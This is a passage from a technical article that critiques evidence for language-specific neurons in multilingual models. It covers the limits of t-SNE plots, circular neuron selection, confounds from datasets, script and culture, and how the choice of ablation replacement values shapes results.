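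Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, showed that every cluster is very likely to be visible after early exaggeration if the data meet two conditions. The distances within each cluster must be nearly equal, and the distances between clusters must be larger by a margin that depends on how much the distances within clusters vary. A cluster is "visible" if each of its points is at least twice as far in the plot from every point outside the cluster as from any point inside it.

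Real data often don't meet these conditions. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked several datasets with known clusters and found violations in all of them, including the handwritten digits that Linderman and Steinerberger had used as an illustration. They also found five datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show. For the three smallest, they tried perplexities from 10 to 150, and none revealed the clusters. Better optimization lowered the t-SNE loss, but the clusters stayed hidden. Another method showed them clearly, even though its layout had a higher t-SNE loss. A t-SNE plot without clusters is therefore weak evidence that the data have none.

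The proofs also apply to a stage of the algorithm that researchers rarely plot. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) points out that they cover the positions right after early exaggeration, with an exaggeration factor much larger than 12, and that the final positions can look quite different. The paper instead studies the arrangements with the lowest possible loss. If all inputs are equally far from one another, the loss is lowest when every point is in the same place. For many random points on a high-dimensional sphere, it is lowest when nearly all of them are in a tiny ball. In practice the algorithm usually stops before reaching the lowest loss, and its useful plots may depend on this.

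### The same plot from strong or weak clusters

The guarantees for t-SNE describe how the plot will look given certain data, but a reader has to infer the data's structure from the plot. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that the strength of the clusters in the data can't be inferred from the plot.

They measure strength with the *silhouette score*. For each input, let $a$ be its average distance to the other inputs in its group and $b$ its average distance to the inputs in the nearest other group. Its score is

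$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the score of the dataset is the average over all inputs. It is near 1 if the groups are far apart compared with their size, near 0 if they are barely separated, and negative if many inputs are closer to another group than to their own.

In the example with six inputs, the distances are $\sqrt{1} = 1$ within groups and $\sqrt{4} = 2$ between them, so the silhouette score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes these distances to $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$ and $\sqrt{104} \approx 10.20$. The score drops to about 0.015 because inputs in the same group are now almost as far apart as inputs in different groups.

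The t-SNE plot stays the same. Adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies each exponential in step 1 by the same factor:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2 + C}{2\sigma^2}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{C}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and the neighbour probabilities don't change. The rest of the algorithm uses nothing else from the data. In both versions, the best plot puts each group on a single point, so its silhouette score is 1. The weaker version even meets the two distance conditions from Arora and colleagues' proof, because the distances within each group are all equal.

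Bergam and colleagues prove this in general. For any dataset, another exists with a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots, at every perplexity. They constructed such an "impostor" for a dataset of 2,638 blood cells. It keeps each cell's neighbours in the same order of distance but makes the differences between those distances much smaller. Many researchers first compress their data with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. After this step, the plots no longer match exactly, but Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores.

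### Instability, outliers and central points

Nearly identical datasets can also give different plots. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the squared distances by about 1%. t-SNE produced very different plots depending on the changes. They chose these changes deliberately, and random changes would be very unlikely to produce any particular plot. The result still matters for activations because distances between high-dimensional points are often nearly equal.

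Extreme outliers, however, do not stand out in a t-SNE plot. In step 1, each input's neighbour probabilities add up to one, however far away its neighbours are, so an outlier is always attracted to some other points. Bergam and colleagues proved that, in a large dataset, the gap between one point and all the others is at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest of the plot (or about 3.3 units, if the rest is less than one unit wide). In practice, they rarely saw a gap above 0.2 times the width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. A t-SNE plot is therefore a poor way to find a few images that produce extreme activations in a vision encoder.

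A point in the middle of the data can distort a t-SNE plot more than an outlier can. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated as expected. They then added one point at the average of the others, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. In so many dimensions, the average is closer to most points than they are to one another, so it became the nearest neighbour of nearly every point. They also ran a more realistic test on 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 central points halved the plot's silhouette score, while adding about 1,100 outliers didn't reduce the separation.

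### Thousands of noisy neurons

Noise in a large layer has almost the same effect as the constant in the worked example. One layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's language model has about 20,000 neurons. Suppose that nearly all the neurons in a layer of that size vary randomly from input to input with a standard deviation of 0.05, regardless of the task. The difference between two inputs then has a variance of 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 in each of these neurons. Over 20,000 neurons, this adds about 100 to the squared distance between any two inputs.

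The amount varies from pair to pair, but only by about 1 if the neurons vary independently. Squared distances would be around 101 within a task and 104 between tasks. With two tasks of 100 inputs each, nearly all of an input's 30 nearest neighbours would still come from its own task, so t-SNE should show two clear clusters.

A single neuron could produce the gap of 3. If its activation averages about 1.7 higher on one task than on the other, it adds 1.7² ≈ 3 to the squared distances between tasks. The plot would still show clear clusters even if the other 19,999 neurons were unrelated to the task.

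Bergam and colleagues note that earlier research found this property useful for filtering out noise in high-dimensional data. t-SNE can reveal a weak but consistent signal that would be invisible in the raw distances, although it can't show that the signal is weak.

### What the four plots support

The activations of the language model's specific neurons form clear clusters that match the tasks. Because t-SNE doesn't use task labels, this match is unlikely to be an accident, and it is good evidence that inputs from the same task tend to be neighbours in activation space. The plot doesn't show how large the differences between tasks are, how many neurons they involve, or whether they come from language. The separation could come partly from how Li and colleagues chose these neurons, which was by how much their importance varied between tasks, or from the fact that most of the tasks use different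 datasets.

The distance between the German and French clusters is much weaker evidence. Once two clusters are far enough apart in the data, the neighbour probabilities between them are practically zero. With $2\sigma^2 = 1$, a squared distance of 20 gives an exponential of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and a squared distance of 40 gives about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The second distance is 1.4 times the first, but both values are far too small to affect the plot. The arrangement of such clusters depends largely on the random starting positions. Six clusters also form 15 pairs, and one pair will be the closest however the clusters are arranged.

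The four plots are also difficult to compare with one another. We can reasonably compare whether tasks are mixed or separate, since mixing in a plot often reflects mixing among neighbours in the data. But tight and loose clusters in the data can look equally tight in a plot, because t-SNE adapts the width $\sigma_i$ to each input's surroundings. The plots may also use different numbers of neurons, and t-SNE optimizes each one separately.

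A plot with looser clusters can even come from data with a higher silhouette score. Suppose one group of neurons gives squared distances of 101 within tasks and 104 between them, with variation of about 1 from pair to pair, as above. In a second group, the squared distances average 10 within tasks and 13 between them, but vary by about 3, perhaps because a few neurons dominate the distances. The second group has a silhouette score of about 0.12, eight times the first group's. But with two tasks of 100 inputs, only about 84% of each input's 30 nearest neighbours would come from the same task, compared with nearly all in the first group, so the second plot would probably look more mixed.

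The looser clusters in the vision encoder are therefore weak evidence that visual features are less tied to language. The more mixed plots for general neurons fit Li and colleagues' labels, but they could also reflect noisier neurons or clusters that t-SNE did not show.

### Numbers to report with the plot

Three simple measurements would answer most of these questions. Researchers should calculate them from the original activations rather than the plotted positions, because t-SNE distorts distances. The table assumes six tasks with 100 inputs each, as in Li and colleagues' study.

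| Measurement | What it shows | Score if activations were unrelated to task | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silhouette score | How large the gaps between tasks are, compared with distances within them | About 0 | Noise from many neurons lowers it, even if the tasks are easy to tell apart |
| Neighbour purity | The share of each input's nearest neighbours that come from the same task | About 17% | It can be near 100% even if the gaps are tiny |
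| Held-out classification | How often a simple classifier identifies the task of inputs it wasn't trained on | About 17% | One informative neuron can be enough |

The measurements are most useful together. In the example with 20,000 neurons, the silhouette score of 0.015 and the neighbour purity of close to 100% correctly suggest a small but consistent difference. Researchers could find out how many neurons contribute to this difference by calculating each neuron's correlation ratio, the measure that Tezuka and Inoue used.

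A classifier must be tested on new inputs, because with 600 inputs and several thousand neurons, a linear classifier can usually fit the training data perfectly, even with shuffled labels. Inputs that share a picture should also be kept together in either the training set or the test set. MIT-10M has more than 10 million image-text pairs but only 840,000 images, so the classifier could otherwise succeed by recognizing pictures it had already seen. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) also suggests training a classifier on the full data when the aim is to confirm that known groups are separable.

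Researchers should also repeat the plot with several random starting positions and several perplexities, and report all the settings. With 100 inputs per task, perplexities of 5, 30 and 100 are reasonable. At 100, each input has only 99 others from its own task, so even a perfectly separated task can't supply enough neighbours. If the German and French clusters are neighbours in some runs but not in others, their closeness is meaningless. A pattern that appears in every run is more credible, but repetition can't measure its strength, because the datasets with silhouette scores of 0.5 and 0.015 give the same plots at every perplexity.

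*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2024) offers a more direct way to study a plot's reliability. t-SNE normally assigns positions only to the points in the dataset, but their method extends the map to the whole input space, so researchers can examine where other points would land.

### Common misreadings and good uses

Researchers often use t-SNE for purposes it doesn't suit. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews 136 papers on visual data analysis, 75 of which used t-SNE. More than 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method, and nearly all left out settings such as the perplexity and the random seed. The review also includes interviews with 12 researchers who use t-SNE or UMAP, a newer, similar method. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a plot that was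 easier to interpret or looked better, for example with well-separated clusters.

Cashman and colleagues found similar problems in 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. Many authors treated visible separation as an informal statistical test, and they commonly interpreted distances between clusters even when the method doesn't preserve them. Neither survey covered research on neurons in language models, where the rates could differ. But Li and colleagues' use of their plots has the same problems, including leaving out the settings and comparing distances between clusters.

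From earlier experiments and user studies, Jeon and colleagues conclude that t-SNE is among the best methods for finding neighbours and clusters, but not for judging distances, densities or how well classes separate. They also consider it suitable for finding outliers, which is hard to reconcile with Bergam and colleagues' results, at least for extreme outliers. In one example, Li and Mossel compared t-SNE with PCA on 100 points drawn around each of ten equally distant centres in ten dimensions. t-SNE showed all ten clusters, while PCA, which keeps only two directions, performed much worse.

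t-SNE is therefore most useful early in a study, for finding things to test. A plot of activations might show that one task splits into two clusters, or that a few German inputs lie among the Chinese ones. Researchers could then look at those images and discover, for example, that some have no readable text or carry the wrong label. They can check such a discovery without relying on the plot.

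## Other explanations for clusters: neuron selection, datasets and script

The six tasks in MNAFT may well be separate in the original activations as well as in the plots, but language is only one possible reason for this. The tasks also differ in their pictures, kinds of text, prompts and, in some cases, script. Li and colleagues chose the language-specific neurons because their importance scores differed between tasks, and that selection alone could create some separation.

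### Circular selection

Neuroscientists know this last problem well. A brain scanner measures activity in about 100,000 small volumes called voxels, and researchers often select the voxels that respond more to one condition than to another. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) warned against "double dipping", or using the same data to select voxels and then to analyse them. Some voxels look responsive by chance, and the selection favours them, so the analysis then finds a response in them.

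They demonstrated the problem using brain data from people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. First they used all the data to select voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions. Then they trained a simple classifier on half of the data and tested it on the other half. It identified both the kind of object and the kind of judgement with over 90% accuracy, and it did about as well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

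When they selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance (50%). On the real data, accuracy also fell to chance for the judgement, but for the object it fell to about 75% and remained significant. Circular selection had therefore produced the effect for the judgement and exaggerated the effect for the object.

A milder version occurs when the selection and the analysis use different but related measurements. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They selected voxels by comparing A with D, then tested those voxels for a difference between A and B. Although the region responded equally to both, the test found a difference at the 5% significance level in 20 of 100 simulations, because voxels in which noise raised the activity in A were more likely to be selected.

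MNAFT resembles this second case. It selects neurons by their importance scores (activation times gradient), while the plots show only activations. If Li and colleagues plotted the same test items they used for scoring, a chance difference in activation could affect both the selection and the plot.

However, the link is weaker than in the brain-scanning example. A neuron's scores can vary between tasks because its gradient varies, even if its activation doesn't. The scores also use absolute values, so a neuron that outputs +2 on half the items and −2 on the other half can score highly even though its average activation is zero.

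### How much separation can noise produce?

An example with pure noise gives an idea of the size of the effect. Every activation in a layer is an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, regardless of the task. There are six tasks with 100 items each. A researcher averages each neuron's activations on each task and keeps the 10% of neurons whose averages vary most. This selection is more circular than MNAFT's because it uses the plotted activations directly.

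An average of 100 such numbers has a variance of 1/100. The ratio

$$F = \frac{100}{5}\sum_{t=1}^{6}\left(\bar h_t - \bar h\right)^2$$

therefore averages 1 across all neurons, where $\bar h_t$ is a neuron's average on task $t$ and $\bar h$ is the mean of its six averages. Since $5F$ follows a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom, the top 10% of neurons have an average $F$ of about 2.36.

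Two inputs from the same task have an average squared difference of 2 in each neuron. For inputs from different tasks, the average is $2 + 2(F-1)/100$. With $F = 2.36$, the selection therefore adds $2(2.36-1)/100$, or about 0.027 per neuron, to the squared distance between inputs from different tasks. Over 1,000 selected neurons, this adds about 27.

Squared distances also vary from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8n}$ for $n$ neurons, or about 89 here, so the gap between tasks is only 0.3 standard deviations. The gap would be much larger with fewer items, because their averages would vary more by chance.

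| Items per task | Added to squared distances between tasks | In standard deviations | Share of ten nearest neighbours from the same task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 136 | 1.5 | About 75% |
| 100 | 27 | 0.3 | About 30% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 0.03 | About 18% |

Without any selection, the last column would be about 17% in every row. With 20 items per task, a t-SNE plot would probably show clusters matching the tasks, even though the activations are pure noise. With 100 items, the tasks would look mostly mixed.

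The gap in standard deviations grows with the square root of the number of selected neurons. Each of Li and colleagues' plots shows neurons from a single layer. If they selected 10% of a layer in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they would have about 1,900 neurons and the gap would be 0.4 standard deviations, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the clear clusters in the plot of the language model's language-specific neurons.

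The selection also affects the remaining neurons. In the noise example, the other 90% have an average $F$ of about 0.85, so inputs from different tasks are slightly closer together than inputs from the same task. With 9,000 of these "general" neurons, the gap is −0.1 standard deviations for 100 items per task and −0.5 for 20. A plot of general neurons could therefore look more mixed than a plot of randomly chosen neurons. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives a similar example from neuroscience, in which researchers find no overall change in a group of neurons, but find that the two halves respond differently after splitting the group by initial activity.

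These figures depend on the neurons and items being independent. Real neurons are often correlated, which weakens the effect. If the 1,000 selected neurons consist of 100 groups of ten near-copies, the gap stays at 27 but the standard deviation is about three times larger, so the gap is 0.1 standard deviations. Similar items strengthen the effect. If the 100 items in a task are five versions each of 20 pictures, they behave more like 20 independent items, and noise could produce visible clusters.

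The example also makes every neuron equally noisy. In a real layer, sorting by variance would partly select the noisiest neurons instead of those with the largest chance differences relative to their noise. That would bring the selected neurons' average $F$ closer to 1.

### Six tasks from four datasets

The clusters therefore more likely reflect real differences between the inputs, though not necessarily differences in language. Li and colleagues attribute the closeness of the German-to-English and French-to-English clusters to similarity between languages, but the datasets could also explain it.

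The French-to-English task comes from IIMT, and the German-to-English task in this comparison presumably does too. If so, both use the same kind of plain image and sentences from translated TED talks. The two tasks with Chinese come from different datasets, one with product photographs and the other with sentences from OPUS. Even if the neurons responded only to the type of picture and text, we would expect the German and French clusters to be closer together than the two with Chinese.

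The six tasks include a better test, because German to English appears in two datasets. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Pair of tasks | Dataset | If clusters reflect languages | If clusters reflect datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German–English in IIMT and in MIT-10M | Different | Close | Far apart |
| German–English and French–English in IIMT | Same | Farther apart than the pair above | Close |
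| German–English and English–German in MIT-10M | Same | Unclear, as the direction differs | Close |
| Chinese–English in ECOIT and English–Chinese in OPUS-MIT-5M | Different | Unclear, as the direction differs | Far apart |

Li and colleagues don't compare the two German-to-English clusters in their discussion. Since t-SNE distorts the distances between clusters, a comparison should use the original activations.

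Researchers could also make this comparison for each neuron. For example, a neuron might average 2.0 on German to English in IIMT, 1.9 on French to English in IIMT and 0.5 on German to English in MIT-10M. Its average would then differ by only 0.1 between source languages but by 1.5 between datasets. If its importance scores followed the same pattern, MNAFT would probably classify it as language-specific, even though it mainly distinguishes the datasets. Li and colleagues already have the data to count how many of their language-specific neurons are like this.

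Datasets could also explain why the vision encoder's clusters are less distinct. The two IIMT tasks use the same kind of picture and differ mainly in the words on it, so their clusters could easily overlap. The two MIT-10M tasks might overlap for the same reason. This overlap would occur even if the encoder's neurons responded only to the type of picture.

*MMNeuron* (2024) applies LAPE's entropy score to five domains of images and text instead of to languages, and calls the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy "domain-specific". The same method could label a neuron that responds to product pictures domain-specific in such a study, but Chinese-specific in a language study where all the Chinese text came from product pictures.

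### Prompts and style

The prompts also differ between tasks. One of the templates that Li and colleagues used to score neurons names the source and target languages and includes the source text, so all German-to-English prompts contain the word "German" and all French-to-English prompts contain "French". If the plots use the same prompts, a neuron that responds to the word "German" in an instruction would help separate the two tasks, even if it didn't respond to German text.

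How much this matters depends on how Li and colleagues combined the token positions. A few words of the prompt would have little weight in an average over several hundred image tokens, but the wording could matter a great deal if they recorded activations only at the end of the prompt.

Differences in style can affect even language-specific neurons or features. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, applied a version of LAPE to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a much larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. In Llama 3.2 1B, they found that 540 of about two million features were specific to one of 15 languages.

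An automated method described one of the English features as responding to conversational language, such as filler words and hesitations, and another as responding to formal or factual writing, such as dates, numbers and lists. Both may be English features, but their activity would still differ between English TED talks and English product descriptions. So if English neurons activate differently on two tasks, the cause isn't necessarily a difference in language.

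### Clusters in an untrained network

Inputs can form clusters even in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests, found brain activity related to the people's emotions.

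The 2025 paper describes a similar experiment with BERT, an older language model, in which all the model's weights were random. A simple classifier used the model's activations on 300 film-review sentences to predict whether each was positive or negative, and did better than chance. Activations computed with random weights can still carry information about which words a sentence contains, and words such as "terrible" help predict sentiment.

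German and French sentences contain mostly different tokens, so they would produce different activations even in an untrained language model. An untrained vision encoder would also produce different activations for plain backgrounds and product photographs. Clusters in a trained model are therefore evidence of learned specialization only if they are clearer than those in an untrained copy, or different in kind.

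### Script or language?

Chinese also uses a different script from German, French and English, which is another possible reason for the positions of the clusters. Script could affect studies of text-only models too, since a neuron that responds to Chinese characters could be mistaken for one specific to the Chinese language.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tried to separate script from language in four text-only models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They chose 11 languages from FLORES+, a collection of the same sentences in many languages. Nine of the 11 have non-Latin scripts, and the researchers used a standard program to convert their text into Latin letters (*romanisation*). Where possible, they made one version with diacritics (marks such as the line in "ā") and one without.

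Verma and colleagues ran LAPE separately on the original text and on each romanised version, then compared the lists of neurons using *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the neurons for Hindi respond to the language whatever its script, the lists for original and romanised Hindi should be nearly the same.

The similarity averaged about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B, where it was mostly below 0.3, and about 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. Overlap with the English neurons was close to zero, so sharing letters with English is not enough to make romanised Hindi activate English neurons. Even the two romanised versions of a language shared few neurons.

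Verma and colleagues describe the lists as nearly disjoint, which is too strong for the larger model. If two lists are equally long, a Jaccard similarity of 0.25 means they share 40% of their neurons. Two random lists, each containing 1% of a model's neurons, would have a similarity of only about 0.005. A substantial minority of the listed neurons therefore seem to be tied to the language, whichever script it is written in.

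Romanisation also changes nearly all the tokens, so one might expect the lists to differ in the earliest layers and agree later. In Llama-3.2-1B, their similarity rose in the middle layers but peaked at only about 0.3.

For comparison, Verma and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence, which disrupts the grammar but keeps the script and most of the tokens. The lists then had an average similarity of about 0.6, and often more than 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and Russian. Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't normally put spaces between words, so a program that shuffled text at the spaces would barely change their sentences. The Korean and Russian results are more convincing because both languages use spaces.

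Most neurons that LAPE finds therefore depend more on which characters or tokens occur than on their order. We would expect this, since LAPE's activity threshold removes most neurons that respond only to particular grammatical constructions.

### Unfamiliar text

Romanised text may also be unfamiliar to the models. A neuron could be tied to Japanese as a language but stay inactive on romanised Japanese because the model doesn't understand the text. To check this, Verma and colleagues asked the models to translate original and romanised sentences into English. They scored the translations with BERTScore, which measures how similar in meaning a translation is to a reference. These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B:

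| Language | Original script | Romanised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Bulgarian | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that the larger models understand romanised text and that unfamiliarity can't be the only reason for the low overlap. This is reasonable for Russian but much less convincing for Japanese, where the score fell by about four fifths. The larger Llama model also translated romanised text better than the smaller one and had more overlap between its lists, which suggests that familiarity matters.

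Serbian would make a better test, because people commonly write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. A model has probably seen a fair amount of text in each, and converting one script into the other loses almost no information. In romanised Chinese, by contrast, many different characters can have the same spelling.

Running LAPE again on romanised text also changes the comparison between languages. A neuron might be active on 60% of Hindi tokens in either script, but on few tokens in any other language's usual script. If it is also active on romanised Marathi and Bengali, LAPE may no longer select it for Hindi, although its response to Hindi hasn't changed. A simpler test would be to keep the original list of Hindi neurons and measure how active they are on romanised Hindi.

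### Neurons that survive a change of script

Script alone can't explain why LAPE selected the neurons that are on both the original and romanised lists. Verma and colleagues tested whether each neuron's average activation could be used to predict known properties of languages, such as language family, grammar and sound systems. They tested the predictions on languages they had left out when fitting them. In most comparisons, neurons on both lists gave better predictions than neurons on only one.

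This suggests that the shared neurons are more closely related to the languages themselves. However, the exact scores are hard to interpret because the language database has many properties to predict, and Verma and colleagues used the best score within each group of properties. With so few languages, some neurons will match some property by chance. This problem affects all the lists, so the difference between the lists is more informative than the scores.

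Script could help explain why the two tasks with Chinese stand apart from the others in MNAFT, but German and French use almost the same letters. If researchers found neurons that reliably separated German from French on otherwise identical pictures, script would be a poor explanation, though spelling and vocabulary would still be possible ones.

### Culture or language?

Text in different languages also tends to be about different things. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate neurons for a culture from neurons for its language in four language models. They studied English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian.

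Their method has three steps.

1. Use LAPE on Wikipedia text, with 100 million tokens per language, to find language neurons.
2. Use the same entropy score on a collection called MUREL, with 10 million tokens per culture, to find culture neurons. MUREL combines 69 datasets of material such as proverbs, social norms and survey answers.
3. Remove the language neurons from the list of culture neurons. They call the remainder "pure" culture neurons.

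On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were pure. Namazifard and Galke then switched neurons off by setting them to zero and measured how much worse the models predicted other MUREL text. Switching off the pure culture neurons had 76.3% of the effect of switching off all the culture neurons. Switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect.

These results show that the pure culture neurons matter for predicting MUREL text, but not that they respond to culture. The language neurons came from Wikipedia and the culture neurons from MUREL, so the subtraction removes neurons that respond to German in both collections but keeps those that respond to German only in MUREL. Some of the neurons it keeps could respond to informal German, short statements or the format of a survey.

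Other neurons may be close to the 1% cutoff and pass it in only one collection by chance. When Zhang and colleagues switched between two sets of school-level maths problems, 19% of the language-specific neurons changed, and there is no reason to call those neurons cultural. Wikipedia and MUREL differ much more than those two sets do, so the true share of pure culture neurons could be far below 56.7%.

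Namazifard and Galke's neuron count for Qwen2.5-7B is also odd. They found 1,004 neurons, supposedly 1% of the total, but the model has about 530,000 neurons in its feed-forward blocks, so 1% would be about 5,300. The number 1,004 is 1% of 28 × 3,584, the number of layers times the width of the residual stream. The Qwen results may therefore cover different units or only part of each block.

A better test would vary language and culture separately. Researchers could translate German proverbs and survey answers into English and Persian, and Persian ones into English and German. A neuron for German culture should respond to the proverbs and answers from Germany in all three languages, while a neuron for the German language should respond to German text about either culture. The same approach could help with MNAFT, where one of the two tasks involving Chinese always pairs Chinese text with products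 from a Chinese shopping site.

### Controls

Researchers can test most of these explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Control | What researchers do | Explanation it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out selection | Choose neurons on one set of items and plot their activations on another | Circular selection |
| Shuffled labels | Assign items to tasks at random and repeat the selection | How much separation selection can produce from chance differences |
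| Random weights | Repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the model | Differences already present in the inputs |
| Neutral prompts | Leave out the name of the source language | Words in the prompt |
| Parallel text on identical images | Print the same sentence in several languages on the same picture | Pictures, topic and style |
| Romanisation | Print the same language in two scripts | Script |

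Held-out selection is the simplest of these. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend it whenever researchers can't show that the selection and the later analysis are independent. If data are scarce, they suggest cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly set aside a different part of the data for testing. Each time, researchers have to select the neurons again using only the remaining data.

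Shuffling the labels also takes little compute. Researchers can calculate each neuron's importance score on each of the 600 items once and store the results. For each shuffle, they only have to assign the items to six random groups of 100, recalculate the group averages and sort the neurons again. They can then measure what share of each item's nearest neighbours come from the same group. If the share is higher for the real tasks than for every one of 99 shuffles, the probability of this happening by chance is about 1%. That would rule out selection and chance as the whole explanation, but the difference could still come from the datasets.

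*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparisons with random weights as one option. Researchers can also reset a single block of the network or use a partly trained version of the model. Resetting only the last block, for example, would show whether its weights contribute to the clusters or whether the inputs were already separate when they reached it.

Parallel text on identical images is the most informative control for image translation. Researchers could print each of 100 FLORES+ sentences in German, French and Chinese on the same background, in the same colour and a similar font, and use the same request for every image, such as translating the text into English. Some differences would remain, because German sentences are usually longer than Chinese ones and take up more of the picture. Researchers could reduce these differences by choosing sentences of similar printed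 length or changing the letter size.

This design would also directly test both labels. Each German input has a French and a Chinese counterpart with the same meaning and background. If a German input's nearest neighbour is usually another German sentence, the neurons compared mainly distinguish languages. If it is usually the French or Chinese version of the same sentence, they mainly respond to the meaning or the picture. Specific neurons should show the first pattern and general neurons the second, even on sentences that researchers didn't use to select them. Giving each language version a different background from the same set would separate the effect of meaning from that of the picture.

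## Testing language neurons by switching them off or forcing them on

Controls such as parallel text and shuffled labels can show that a group of neurons responds to language, but not that the model depends on them to process or generate it. To test that, researchers have to change the neurons' activations and measure the effect on the output.

### Designing the test

Suppose researchers have a list of German neurons. A sound test of the list would go as follows.

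1. Choose the neurons on one dataset and test them on another.
2. Switch the neurons off and measure performance in German and in every other language. If all languages suffer equally, the neurons are important but not specific to German.
3. Do the same with several random sets of equal size, drawn from the same layers and about as active as the German neurons.
4. Repeat the test with different replacement values, such as zero and an average.
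5. Use several kinds of task, including some in which the model has to write German.

Even this test can miss important neurons if others have the same effect. Suppose three neurons each add 2 to the model's score for German words, and the model writes German whenever the total is above 1.5. Switching off one neuron leaves 4 and switching off two leaves 2, so the model stops writing German only when all three are off. Researchers can look for this kind of overlap by switching off larger and larger sets of neurons. Tang and colleagues did this for French in LLaMA-2-70B. As they raised the share of neurons that LAPE selects from 0 to 10%, the model became much worse at predicting French text but only slightly worse at predicting text in other languages, apart from Spanish.

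Setting a neuron to a value it doesn't normally take can exaggerate its role. If a neuron outputs about 5 on all text, later layers may rely on this constant. Setting it to zero would then harm performance in every language, even though the neuron carries no information about which language the text is in. Massive activations are an extreme case. Setting them to zero ruined LLaMA2-7B's accuracy, but replacing them with their averages did no harm.

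The choice of replacement value therefore decides what the test measures. These are the main options for German neurons on German text:

| Replacement value | What the test removes | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | The neuron's whole contribution | Later layers may miss a constant that has nothing to do with German |
| Average over all languages | All information about the input | Several neurons at their averages may still be an unusual combination |
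| Average over the other languages | The difference between German and other text | It misses anything the neuron does equally in all languages |
| Average over German text | Differences between German inputs | It can't show whether the model needs the neuron's usual German level |

### When zero is not "off"

In gated models, zero may be higher than a neuron's usual value. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, measured activations in Llama 3.1 8B. On English text the average was −0.26 and the 75th percentile was −0.05, so more than three quarters of the values were negative. (These are probably the inputs to Swish, because the 10th percentile was −0.68 and Swish never outputs less than −0.28.)

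Setting a neuron's gate value to zero switches it off in the sense that the neuron then adds nothing to the residual stream. But if a German neuron's gate value is slightly negative on French text, setting it to zero also moves it closer to its value on German text.

This seems to happen in practice. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, gave three small models incomplete Indonesian sentences about facts. They changed the models' English neurons and counted how often the English answer became more likely relative to the Indonesian one. This happened in 84%, 100% and 99% of cases when they set the neurons to zero, although that should have made English less likely. It happened in 34%, 10% and 5% of cases when they set the neurons to the 10th percentile of their activations.

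Setting neurons to much lower values has problems too. Gurgurov and colleagues tried to stop models from answering in English and other major languages. Zero had too little effect, so they used −1 in Llama-3.1-8B and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo. With its English neurons at −1, Llama answered a few English questions in Spanish, French or Russian. With its French neurons suppressed as well, it switched mostly to Russian. They see this as a "fallback" order among languages. But they seem to have applied these values to the gate, where Swish can't produce them. Setting a neuron to −1 reverses its effect instead of removing it, so the experiment doesn't show which language the model would use without those neurons.

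Replacing activations with their average can also hurt performance. When Mondal and colleagues did this to Llama's Chinese neurons, using the average on Chinese text, the share of exactly correct answers on a Chinese reading test fell from 56% to 10%. Setting the activations to zero lowered it only to 33%. Yet a more lenient score that credits overlapping words fell from 77.5 to about 63 in both cases. The average seems to have changed the form of the answers more than their content.

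### Switching off LAPE's neurons

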